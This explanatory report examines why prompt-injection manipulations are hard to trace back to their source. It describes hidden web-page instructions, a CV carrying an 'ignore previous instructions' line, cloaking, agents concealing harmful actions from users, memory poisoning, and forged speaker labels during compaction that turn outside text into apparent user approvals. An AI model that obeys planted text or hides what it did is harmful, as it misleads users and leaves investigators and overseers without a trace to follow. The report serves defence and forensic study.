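# Why the origin of a prompt-injected manipulation is hard to trace after the fact

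## Prompt injection and what it means to find its origin

A prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instruction. The system is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and writing assistants. The attack needs no malicious code, and a sentence of plain English can be enough. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the problem to September 2022, when the developer Simon Willison coined the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the database runs them. Finding the origin of an injection means working back from something the AI system produced, such as a false sentence in a report or a payment nobody ordered, to the planted text, the document that held it and, where the evidence allows, whoever put it there.

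### Why a model can take data for instructions

A language model works from its context, which is all the text it receives for one response. Each time, the surrounding software builds the context by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents fetched for the task, the results of earlier steps and notes from previous sessions. It then splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete.

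Nothing in that procedure reliably separates instructions from other text. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports security researcher Ariel Fogel's explanation that this is because models process their input as a single token sequence, with no dependable way to give the developer's instructions more authority than a web page. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can pass a customer's typed name to a database separately from the command that uses it, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Developers can make attacks harder by putting tags around outside text and training the model to prefer real instructions, but David C thinks there is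 a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

The same post gives the example of a recruiter's tool that tells a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate adds invisible text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may obey the hidden text as an instruction.

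That is an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, and the injected text is easy to trace because it is in the user's own message. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text in material that the system will later read on someone else's behalf, so the user is the victim. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned page can reach every user whose software fetches it.

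Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers had previously assumed that whoever prompted a model was its user. The team attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, then running on GPT-4, and test applications of their own. They found that text on a web page, even text invisible to a human reader, could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar. They also listed other routes, including emails, snippets that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chatbot, and short instructions that make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Among other harms, they described how an injected model can summarise a document wrongly, leave out a source or insert an undisclosed advertisement. They also observed that the model might run further searches to find support for the planted claim, which complicates any later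 check of its citations.

Several features of newer systems give injected text more ways to reach the model. Retrieval automatically fetches documents that match a request, from the web or a company's own files, for the model to read. An agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses and uses tools over several steps. Each request it makes to outside software, such as fetching a page or sending an email, is a tool call, and the result is added to the context as text. Memory is text that the system saves and adds to later contexts, so a page it read in March can affect an answer in June.

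### Injection outside the laboratory

People plant such text on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for almost 4,000 telltale phrases. Nearly all the addresses came from an October 2025 snapshot by the public archive Common Crawl. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. These counts are minimums because a keyword search misses unusual wordings. About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as HTML comments and metadata.

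Their purposes varied. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt or pollute the output of whatever machine read them, around 4,000 came from sites trying to protect personal data or copyright, and 1,040 promoted content or products. One site repeated an instruction on 540 pages to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and to trust no other. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar case in which footer text on a site impersonating a betting platform recommended that site as the only trusted source. Google also scanned Common Crawl and found mostly unsophisticated attempts, though its count of malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

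These are counts of attempts. To measure how often the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the software had stripped the page to plain text, because that removes the markup showing that the instruction was hidden. Small models given plain text followed the instruction in 8% of runs.

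At rates that low, most planted text has no effect on a given reading, but text on a page that many assistants visit has many chances to work. People also have little reason to look for an injection that alters one sentence, so more injections have probably succeeded than are known.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, though its first step resembles the promotional injections above.

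1. A supplier of industrial pumps has a web page with hidden text telling AI tools to call it the only certified supplier. In fact two competitors hold the same certificate.
2. An employee at a manufacturer asks an AI assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant reads 20 web pages, this one among them, and writes a comparison that includes the false claim.
3. A colleague's assistant shortens the comparison to a few paragraphs.
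4. The colleague posts the short version on the company wiki.
5. The wiki's chatbot repeats the claim to anyone who asks about pumps.
6. A partner firm quotes it in a document of its own.

Months later, someone at the partner firm comes across a competitor's certificate and asks where the claim came from. Searching for the quoted sentence may well find the wiki page, but it may not find the supplier's page, because the hidden text there was a command to machines and the quotation is a statement of fact in someone else's words. The links to the 20 pages may also have been lost along the way.

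### Five questions in one

"Where did it come from?" can mean at least five things here, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Question | Answer in the supplier case | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which passage caused the output? | The hidden instruction | The saved context, and a test of what the model writes without that passage |
| By which step did it enter? | The tool call that fetched the supplier's page | A log tying each piece of context to the call that brought it in |
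| Which document held it, and in which version? | The supplier's page as the assistant received it that day | A copy of what the web server sent |
| Who planted it? | The supplier's staff, a contractor or an intruder | Edit and account records held by the site's owner or host |
| Which later copies carry its effect? | The short version, the wiki page, the chatbot's answers, the partner's document | Records of sharing and reuse, some of them in other organisations |

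The entry point is the step at which planted text first entered the AI system. Downstream copies are later documents, messages and stored records that reuse the manipulated content. A good provenance record, which shows where content came from and what people and software did to it, would answer many of the questions in the table. Without one, an investigator has to work on each question separately, because answering one does not answer the next.

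An investigator who finds the hidden instruction in the saved context still doesn't know how it got there. The assistant may have fetched the page itself, or the employee may have pasted the text into their own message, which would then be the entry point, as in the copy-and-paste attack that Greshake and colleagues described. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the origin of the text from its entry point in its method for tracing attacks on agents. It calls the web page the injection source and the tool call that retrieved it the injection point.

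An investigator can easily guess at an origin that the evidence doesn't establish, and the guess will often be right. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave language models the saved records of agents working in a simulated bank and asked which earlier record an agent had cited for a value such as an account number. The agents had cited their sources by short labels like "in-3", and in one condition the researchers withheld the table matching labels to records. In 28 cases the answer depended on that table, so the only justified reply was that the evidence was insufficient. One model, Sonnet, made an unsupported claim in 26 of the 28, and 22 of those claims agreed with the full record. An investigator could not have defended even the correct claims, because nothing in the evidence connected the label to the record. Even the missing table would show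 only which record the agent cited, which may differ from what influenced it.

A logged tool call records a web address, but the content at that address can change. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages that had contained injections in their HTML and found that about 34% of those injections were gone, some because a listing had expired or a form had changed. A site can also send the planted text only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else, a practice called cloaking. An investigator who opens the supplier's page in a browser may therefore see nothing wrong and clear it by mistake. The page may also contain only a pointer to a longer instruction elsewhere, in which case the investigator has two documents to preserve.

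Even a perfect copy of the page does not establish who wrote the injection. In the same survey, 78.4% of injections were in a site's own content, 20.1% were in third-party material on a hosting platform, and 1.4% came from user interactions. For roughly a fifth of them, then, the domain name is a poor guide to who wrote the injection. It can also mislead when the injection is in a site's own content. Google found one elaborate promotional injection that an automated marketing tool had apparently generated and inserted into a website's text. The pump supplier's managers might likewise not know what their page contained. The records that could settle this belong to the supplier or its web host, and the manufacturer cannot get them unless someone cooperates or a court compels disclosure.

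Tracing the claim back to its origin is separate from finding where it spread, which means following it forwards from the first comparison through systems that never touched the hidden text. Even a full confession from the supplier would not reveal who had read the wiki page or which partner had quoted it. The manufacturer could also correct every copy it finds without learning how the claim arose.

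### What an investigator has to start from

Injections that cause actions usually give an auditor a better starting point than injections that change content. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Text planted on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and then clear its working memory. Clearing the memory is an odd tool call at a known time, so an auditor can work back from it to the key and the page. Yao and colleagues' method needs an anomalous call like this and excludes attacks that lead to no tool call. The supplier case has no anomalous call. The assistant fetched web pages and wrote a comparison, as the employee asked, and the only anomaly is a false sentence.

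A malicious email attachment is easier still to trace, because it is a file. A security team can compute its hash, a short string derived from the file's exact contents, and search every mailbox and computer in the company for a match. RFC Editor's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), a technical guide to such traces, calls hashes precise detections for individual files but warns that a trivial change to the file defeats them. Manipulated text is normally altered. The colleague's assistant rewrote the comparison as a matter of course, not to hide anything, and a hash of the original would match nothing on the wiki.

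*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security firm Barracuda, in which an email carried both a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the reader's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant's inbox summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Afterwards, a security team can fingerprint the attachment and search for other copies. From the summary, they have only the assistant's own wording, perhaps a remark that a message needs attention today, which might equally describe an honest email. They can still open the original email in the same inbox and inspect its source. The partner firm with the quotation about pumps would have to trace it back through several rewrites and another company's wiki to find the page it needs to inspect.

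## How a single AI step separates text from its source

In the supplier case, the false claim lost its source as soon as the first assistant wrote it down, before anyone had shortened or shared the comparison. To see why, write that step as

Y = g(S, C1, ..., Cn)

where S is the instruction (the employee's request plus the developer's standing instructions), C1 to Cn are the source texts (the 20 web pages) and Y is the output (the comparison). The model g draws on the whole context and on whatever it learned in training. Y itself is plain text. Nothing in it marks which words owe something to page 3 and which to page 14.

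### Why the output cannot be run backwards

An investigator who has only Y cannot run g in reverse to recover the page responsible, because many different contexts give the same sentence. The assistant could have written that the supplier was the only certified one because of the hidden instruction, because a trade magazine made an honest mistake, or because it misread a page that named one certificate holder as an example. It might also have written the sentence without using any page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) points out that a model can produce identical text whether it took the information from a document or made it up from memory.

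Many different contexts can produce the same output. As a rough count, suppose the model always picks the most likely next token, so that each context has one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible contexts of n tokens and Vᵐ possible outputs of m tokens. If the 20 pages come to 40,000 tokens and the comparison to 500, then on average V to the power of 39,500 contexts share each output. Nearly all of those contexts are gibberish, but many are sensible. For example, someone could reword the delivery terms on page 14 without changing the comparison. Most assistants also choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same context can give different outputs, and a rerun that fails to reproduce the false sentence doesn't rule out that context as the source.

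Some researchers have nevertheless recovered inputs from outputs, but their success depended heavily on what they could observe. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that different inputs lead to different hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally while reading. Someone who had saved those numbers could in principle recover the exact input, but an investigator with a finished document has only the text. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery on a very small model with random inputs of up to ten tokens. Its search recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly from the model's full probability scores for one output token, but only 3.6% from 25 tokens of output text, even with complete access to the model.

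*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) did much better from text alone. It trained a second model to write backwards, from a response to the prompt before it. This model recovered about 65% of prompts exactly from a small Qwen model's responses, and 17% from a Llama model's. But these prompts were only 25 to 30 tokens long, and the second model had been fine-tuned on 400 others from the same collection. A response also tends to reveal the question it answers. The context in the supplier case is more than a thousand times longer, and most of it need not be reflected in the comparison. The method can also propose several prompts that would each lead to a similar response, which is useful for studying a model, but an investigator needs the prompt that was actually used.

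The planted instruction may not appear in the output either. In the supplier case, the claim at least appears there. If the hidden text had instead told the assistant to leave out one competitor, every sentence in the comparison might be true, and the investigator would have nothing to search for.

Attackers who want an agent to act can also try to hide the manipulation from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and left no clue to it in its final response. There were 8,648 successes, including some against every model. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that concealment depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after obeying the injection. If it does, the user can receive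 a normal-looking reply about that task. The harmful tool call may still be in a log, but no one reading the reply would have a reason to check.

Paraphrasing removes the wording that a search would match. Plagiarism researchers face a similar problem. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the plan for a set of shared tasks in text analysis, calls methods based on textual overlap less relevant now that language models can rewrite text. It also describes "merging plagiarism", in which one rewritten paragraph draws on several source paragraphs, so there may be no single original to find.

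Software can still find reworded sources, at least when they are in a collection it can search and the copy keeps their content. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu et al., 2026) describes a task in which four language models generated plagiarised scientific text and teams tried to retrieve the original sources. Six teams sent in 26 submissions that significantly outperformed the organisers' baselines. The pump supplier's hidden text is harder to find, because a search index may omit text that browsers don't display, and many innocent pages about pumps and certificates would resemble the false sentence just as closely. Even a good match would show only that two texts are similar, not that the assistant had read the page.

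### Weighing the possible causes

The false sentence is still evidence, and an investigator can estimate how strong it is. The figures below are invented for the supplier case. At first the investigator knows only that the comparison contains a false statement of some kind. The assumed probabilities for the cause of such a statement are 0.90 for model error, 0.08 for an honest mistake in a source, and 0.02 for an injection. The injection figure has to be low because few pages contain planted text and models seldom obey it.

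Then the investigator reads the sentence. A model that errs can be wrong in many ways and would rarely make this particular claim, so the investigator assumes a chance of 0.01. A mistaken source about pump suppliers might well contain it, with an assumed chance of 0.2. If the assistant obeyed an instruction to make the claim, the assumed chance is 0.9. Using Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, then divides each product by their sum, 0.043.

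| Cause | Before reading the sentence | Chance of this sentence | Product | After reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 21% |
| Honest mistake in a source | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 37% |
| Injection | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 42% |

The sentence raises the probability of injection from 2% to 42%, which is a good reason to investigate. But an investigator who accused the supplier now would more likely than not be wrong. The result also depends heavily on the starting figures, which nobody knows precisely. If injections cause 0.2% of false statements instead of 2%, and model error accounts for the difference, the final probability of injection is about 7%.

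The investigator needs evidence beyond the sentence itself that is much more likely under one cause than under the others. The best would be a copy of the supplier's page as the assistant received it. Suppose a search of that copy would have a 95% chance of finding a hidden instruction if injection was the cause, and a 1% chance if it wasn't. The second figure isn't zero because a page can contain planted text that had no effect. Finding the instruction would then raise the probability of injection from 42% to about 99%.

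Opening the page today is a weaker test. Suppose the page would look clean with probability 0.4 if injection was the cause, because of later edits or cloaking, and with probability 0.99 if it wasn't. A clean page would then lower the probability of injection to about 23% and raise the probability of an honest mistake to about 50%, which isn't enough to justify ending the investigation.

Other evidence would distinguish between the remaining causes. If one of the other 19 pages openly makes the same false claim, an honest mistake becomes more likely. If the model often makes the claim when asked about these suppliers without any web pages, the most likely cause is something it learned in training. The investigator can also remove one passage at a time from the saved context and rerun the model to see whether the claim disappears.

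### The Slack AI case

Many assistants use the obvious fix of having the model name its sources as it writes, but an incident from August 2024 shows how this can fail. The incident involved Slack AI, a feature of the workplace chat service Slack that answers employees' questions from the messages they are allowed to read, with numbered references.

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes two tests by the security firm PromptArmor. In the first, a user had saved an API key, a code that gives software access to a service, in a private channel. An attacker who couldn't read that channel created a public one with no other members and posted an instruction there about how to answer requests for the key. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it put both messages into its context. It answered with a fake error message containing a link to log in again. Clicking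 the link would have sent the key to the attacker's server. The answer cited only the user's private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

The private message supplied the key in that answer, and the attacker's message supplied nearly everything else. The reference was accurate but incomplete, because it led only to the victim's own notes.

In the second test, the user asked for a summary of a colleague's messages and again received the attacker's link, but this time the reference pointed to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called the citation behaviour "fairly stochastic". Two demonstrations are too few to estimate how often Slack AI omitted the attacker's channel from its references, but one omission shows that users couldn't rely on them being complete.

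PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that it considered the evidence insufficient. It wrote that the information in the first video was in a public channel, "as shown in the reference", which all members of a workspace can search. Slack's staff were using the reference to decide whether the user was entitled to see the information. PromptArmor was complaining that a stranger's message had taken control of the answer, which the reference could not show. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, read the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem.

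PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. On 21 August, Slack (2024) said the attack was possible only under very limited circumstances, by someone with an account in the same workspace, and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not say which records it had checked. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the company did not directly confirm that the patch fixed the issue PromptArmor had found, though the dates match.

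In late 2024, Slack still told customers on its help pages that results "include citations to the source message" behind an answer. By 2026, it had changed this to "may include citations", on a page that also lists measures against prompt injection and phishing links. Whatever the reason, the newer wording is more accurate.

### What a model's citation is evidence of

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training, notice a document that agrees and cite it. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the output looks exactly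 as it would if the model had taken the answer from the document.

To look for it, the researchers used Command R+, a large model that its developer had trained to give cited answers. They copied a short phrase from one of its answers into a document it had not cited for that phrase, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was picked at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The researchers did not run the same test without the planted phrase, so some of those citations might have appeared anyway.

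In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the context.

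Planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation to that passage in 52 of 371 claims (14.0%) on one set of Wikipedia-based questions, 64 of 433 (14.8%) on a second and 29 of 319 (9.1%) on a third. On questions about other web text, it did so in only 2.9% of claims. Without the planted words, the model never cited those passages for those claims. This control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the high rate with planted words does not show that the words attracted citations. Wallat and colleagues' 55% may also include citations that the model would have made without planted words.

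Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The study could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a small improvement. But there was little reason to expect one, because the rewards never depended on whether a citation named the passage the model had used.

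The model was arguably only following its instructions to answer from the passages and cite them, since the altered passage did contain the words after they were planted. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and have not checked by hand how often it applies. It makes little difference to an investigator, because on either reading the model can cite a passage that contains matching words but had nothing to do with the answer. A reader who checks the citation will find those words and be reassured.

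Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how the model's tendency to begin a citation changed. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on a shallow match between a name in the question and the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can generate the citation through a partly separate process while it writes the answer, which would explain how it can cite a source that its answer did not come from.

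Attackers can exploit the gap. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) tested whether someone who controls a single source can get a model to give a chosen wrong answer and credit it to a trusted source that doesn't support it. On one small open model, the strongest attack without an explicit instruction raised the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 68%, and the model gave both the wrong answer and the false citation in 13% of cases. Across six small models, the rate of both together ranged from almost zero to 84% and was highest in models that cite readily. Models that never cite are immune to this combined attack, but nobody can audit their answers.

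Even those figures need careful interpretation. Guo removed sources one at a time to see which had influenced the answer most. In the version without instructions, 13 answers combined the wrong claim with the false citation. The attacker's source was the main influence in only 5 of them. In 7 others, the main influence was the cited source, so by that measure the citation named the right document, even though the document did not support the claim. When the attacker's source contained an explicit instruction, it was the main influence in 8 of 13.

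Software that checks whether a cited source supports a claim is of limited help. In Guo's test, such a checker rejected most of the false citations, but it also rejected 59% of the citations in answers that nobody had attacked. Because the checker reads only the cited source, an investigator can learn from a correct rejection that the claim did not come from that source, but not where it did come from.

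The opposite failure, in which an uncited document shapes the answer, is harder to spot because the citations can all be correct. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a question for which a three-billion-parameter model cited the right documents. Removing one of the cited documents barely changed the output, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed it noticeably. This is a single example, and the number seven means little because the paper sets its threshold for "influential" so that roughly half of the documents would normally pass. Still, the mismatch shows that someone who looks for the source of a manipulation only among the cited documents could miss it.

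A model's written reasoning does not reliably show which source influenced its output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that reads news articles and estimates the probability of future events. The researchers removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning showed no change.

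The models in these experiments were small, except for Command R+, so the rates may be quite different in the assistants most companies use. The manufacturer in the supplier case would have to test its own assistant before treating its citations as evidence of origin. If the comparison had cited a respectable trade directory for the false claim, the citation would have shown where the assistant found a plausible reference, and the supplier's page might not have been cited at all.

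## How summaries and agent memory turn outside text into apparent user instructions

If an assistant reads a planted page and repeats its claim in the same session, a saved copy of the context still contains the page, so an investigator can rerun the model without it. An assistant with memory can repeat the claim months later, in a session where it never opened the page. The only trace of the page in that context is a short note in the assistant's own words, which may present the claim as something the user said or wanted.

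### Where the source disappears

Agent memory works in a cycle in which a model writes notes, software stores them and later retrieves the relevant ones, and the agent acts on them. Suppose the employee's assistant in the supplier case keeps notes between sessions.

| Step | In the supplier case | What remains of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Write | In March, a model condenses the session into notes. One of them lists the supplier as the user's preferred source of certified pumps. | The page is still in the context, so the model could name it, but it may have no instruction to do so |
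| Store | A database keeps the note, and the assistant no longer has the conversation. | Whatever the note and its database fields contain |
| Retrieve | In June, the employee asks for help with an order. The software adds the note to the context because it mentions pumps. | The note appears among the user's real preferences |
| Act | The assistant recommends the supplier or places an order. | The saved context contains the note but no web page |

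The write step matters most because it is the last time the page and the note are available together, so a model or program could still connect them. In agent memory, provenance laundering, which means rewriting outside content so that it appears to come from a more trusted source such as the user, happens at this step.

A stored note can lose its source even when nobody attacks the system. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations. Kwon gave them a remark that a user had mentioned a colleague's promotion to administrator. In all ten trials, both products stored as a fact that the colleague was an administrator. A simpler store that kept the original wording never did this. Without the words "a user mentioned", the note no longer shows that the claim was hearsay, and an honest rumour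 can produce the same note as a planted lie.

Nothing visible has to happen between March and June. Louck (2026) points out in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that a poisoned memory is harmless until it activates, so there is nothing to detect while it sits in storage. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, describes the result as a single-run attack becoming a "long-horizon provenance failure".

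In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated such delays with six current models. Each worked as a back-office assistant for 60 sessions and read outside documents containing planted items, such as a false payment account for a supplier. A request that depended on the item came 1 to 40 sessions later. For someone who uses an assistant once each working day, 40 sessions is eight weeks, so the step that made a wrong payment possible may be weeks in the past by the time anyone notices the payment. With no defence, the planted items caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of that difference arose when the models read the documents, since Haiku saved 6% of the planted items and Llama saved all of them.

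### Links that plant a preference

Companies already try to exploit this delay. Microsoft (2026) calls one such technique AI Recommendation Poisoning. A web page offers a "Summarize with AI" button that links to an AI assistant, with a prompt already written into the web address. When a user clicks the button, the assistant opens and receives the prompt, containing instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

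Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. Website owners can add the buttons with ready-made code, which its promoters market as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

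Microsoft does not report how often these attempts succeed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot assistant. Microsoft says that when the technique works, the assistant treats the planted text as a legitimate user preference.

In this attack, clicking a link places a prompt in the user's own turn. Even a system that recorded every speaker perfectly would attribute the instruction to the user, so an investigator needs a record of the click or the web address to find its origin.

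Microsoft gives the example of a finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud providers and receives a strong recommendation for one of them. Weeks earlier, the finance chief had clicked a summary button on a blog post and then forgotten about it. Microsoft supplies searches that a security team can run over emails, chat messages and clicks to find links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The sample searches cover a week, and the team can extend them to 30 days. They would still miss a click from six weeks ago, even though the preference it planted could remain in the assistant's memory. The user can look through the saved memories and delete a suspicious one, but this doesn't identify the page it came from.

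### A web page becomes the user's history

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often writing outside text to memory makes it look like the user's. In Task A of their experiment, an agent reads outside content and a model condenses it into a memory. In Task B, a separate, later task, the agent retrieves that memory and may take a high-risk action that the user never requested.

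In the paper's main example, a web page contains a remark about resuming a workflow called PM-A011 when setting up monitors in future. The memory writer stores this as a "user workflow memory". The memory keeps the instruction but not the web page it came from, so the agent in Task B appears to be following its user's established habit. In one run on a test website, a similar memory led the agent to post a review that nobody had asked for.

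The researchers adapted cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Six small open models wrote the memories, with 96 malicious cases for each model. Between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented the outside content as user history, an established workflow or something similarly authoritative. The agent then took the unauthorised action in only 5.2% to 49.0% of cases, so a test that counted only harmful actions would have missed most of the false memories.

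Summarising outside text made the attack less likely to succeed but much harder to trace. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model writing the summaries, the attack succeeded in 5.2% of the AgentDojo cases, compared with every case when the researchers stored the raw text. But 96.9% of the summaries disguised where the text had come from, whereas the raw text showed its origin.

The laundering was nearly total partly because Xu and colleagues told the writer to produce helpful memories and did not ask it to track how trustworthy each source was. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The rates show what can happen when the writer isn't asked to track sources, but a larger model with better instructions might do much better.

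They also tested whether software could identify the source of a finished memory from its wording. A filter that looked for signs of outside origin did not change the attack success rate. Another method inferred from the text whether a memory came from the user or from outside. Its strict version blocked every legitimate action, and its permissive version let through 98.4% of the attacks. An injected memory described as user history reads the same way as real user history, so such a method cannot tell them apart.

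### A gate between memory and action

Xu and colleagues' defence keeps the source outside the text that the model writes. The platform (the software that runs the agent) attaches a record to each memory with its source, its level of trust and the changes it has gone through. The model can write whatever it likes in the memory itself, including that the user confirmed something, without altering this record. The levels run from unknown at the bottom, through outside content, trusted tools, user history and user confirmation, to the system itself. Every claim in a memory then obeys the rule

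authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority(s) among the sources s that support the claim

A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source. Suppose a note combines the delivery date the employee gave with the supplier's statement about certification. The date keeps the authority of the user's own words, but the certification claim has only the authority of a web page. The only exception is when the platform itself records a confirmation event for the same user, target and type of action.

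Before a tool call, a gate identifies the memories that support the call's details, such as the account number or the recipient. It compares the lowest trust level among those memories with the risk of the action. Outside content is enough for looking something up. Opening a saved workflow requires user history, and sending, deleting, paying or changing a password requires user confirmation. If the gate can't determine which memory supports a detail, it uses the lowest trust level among all the candidates. No language model takes part in the decision, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

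The gate blocked all 629 malicious cases that the researchers built from recorded AgentDojo runs, and with complete records it allowed all the confirmed legitimate actions. Both results depend on the platform's records being intact. When the researchers deleted the source information from 20% of cases, the attacks still failed, but the gate allowed only 81% of legitimate actions. Forged records did more harm, letting 8.8% of attacks succeed when 10% of cases had false confirmations and 11.2% when 10% of risky actions were mislabelled as harmless.

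They also relabelled 10% of outside sources as user history. No attack succeeded, because risky actions require a confirmation and user history doesn't count as one. But an investigator relying on those labels would have blamed the user for text that came from a web page.

The gate would also not stop the false sentence in the supplier case, because the assistant only reads pages and writes a comparison, which requires the lowest usable level of trust. The record the gate relies on would be more useful than the gate, since a note that still named the supplier's page would immediately show the investigator the entry point.

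Enforcing such labels makes agents involve the user more often. Motwani tested a similar defence, under which a planted item succeeded only if a simulated user approved it. With no attacker present, the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user. Showing the models the labels without enforcing them reduced the rate of wrong actions to 0–1% for four of the six, but the rate was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama.

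The least-trusted-source rule can also make the user's own words untrusted if software applies it to whole notes. In Motwani's labels-only condition, the software merged notes on the same topic and gave the result the lowest trust level of its parts, so a user's statement became untrusted once it was merged with an outside document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then asked the user again, and 55 of its 130 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied. An investigator reading such a note would find the user's words labeled as an outsider's, which is the opposite of laundering. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart removed the effect.

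### Compaction in coding agents

An agent can lose track of where text came from even without a long-term memory feature. When a long conversation fills the context, many agents replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this step in nine coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit software for a developer.

The software around the model stores a conversation as separate messages, each with a field for the speaker (user, assistant or tool) and a field for the text. Four of the agents (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep these fields when they pass the conversation to the model that writes the summary. The other five (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) first join the messages into one string, with a text label before each message naming the speaker.

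Nothing in that string distinguishes a label added by the software from the same characters in a web page. An attacker can therefore imitate the user's label in a document and follow it with a statement in the user's voice. The summarising model processes this as another message from the user and, as its task requires, records it as the user's instruction.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in all nine agents, giving each standing permission to run a certain command. Dabirsiaghi then ran each agent's real summarising instructions five times on each of three models. The summary presented the approval as the user's own in all 15 trials for each of pi, opencode and Aider, 14 of 15 for OpenHands and 13 of 15 for Cline. This never happened in the 60 trials of the four agents that kept the speaker in a separate field. Their summaries often included the planted words too, but as content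 from a document, so an investigator would still know to look for the document.

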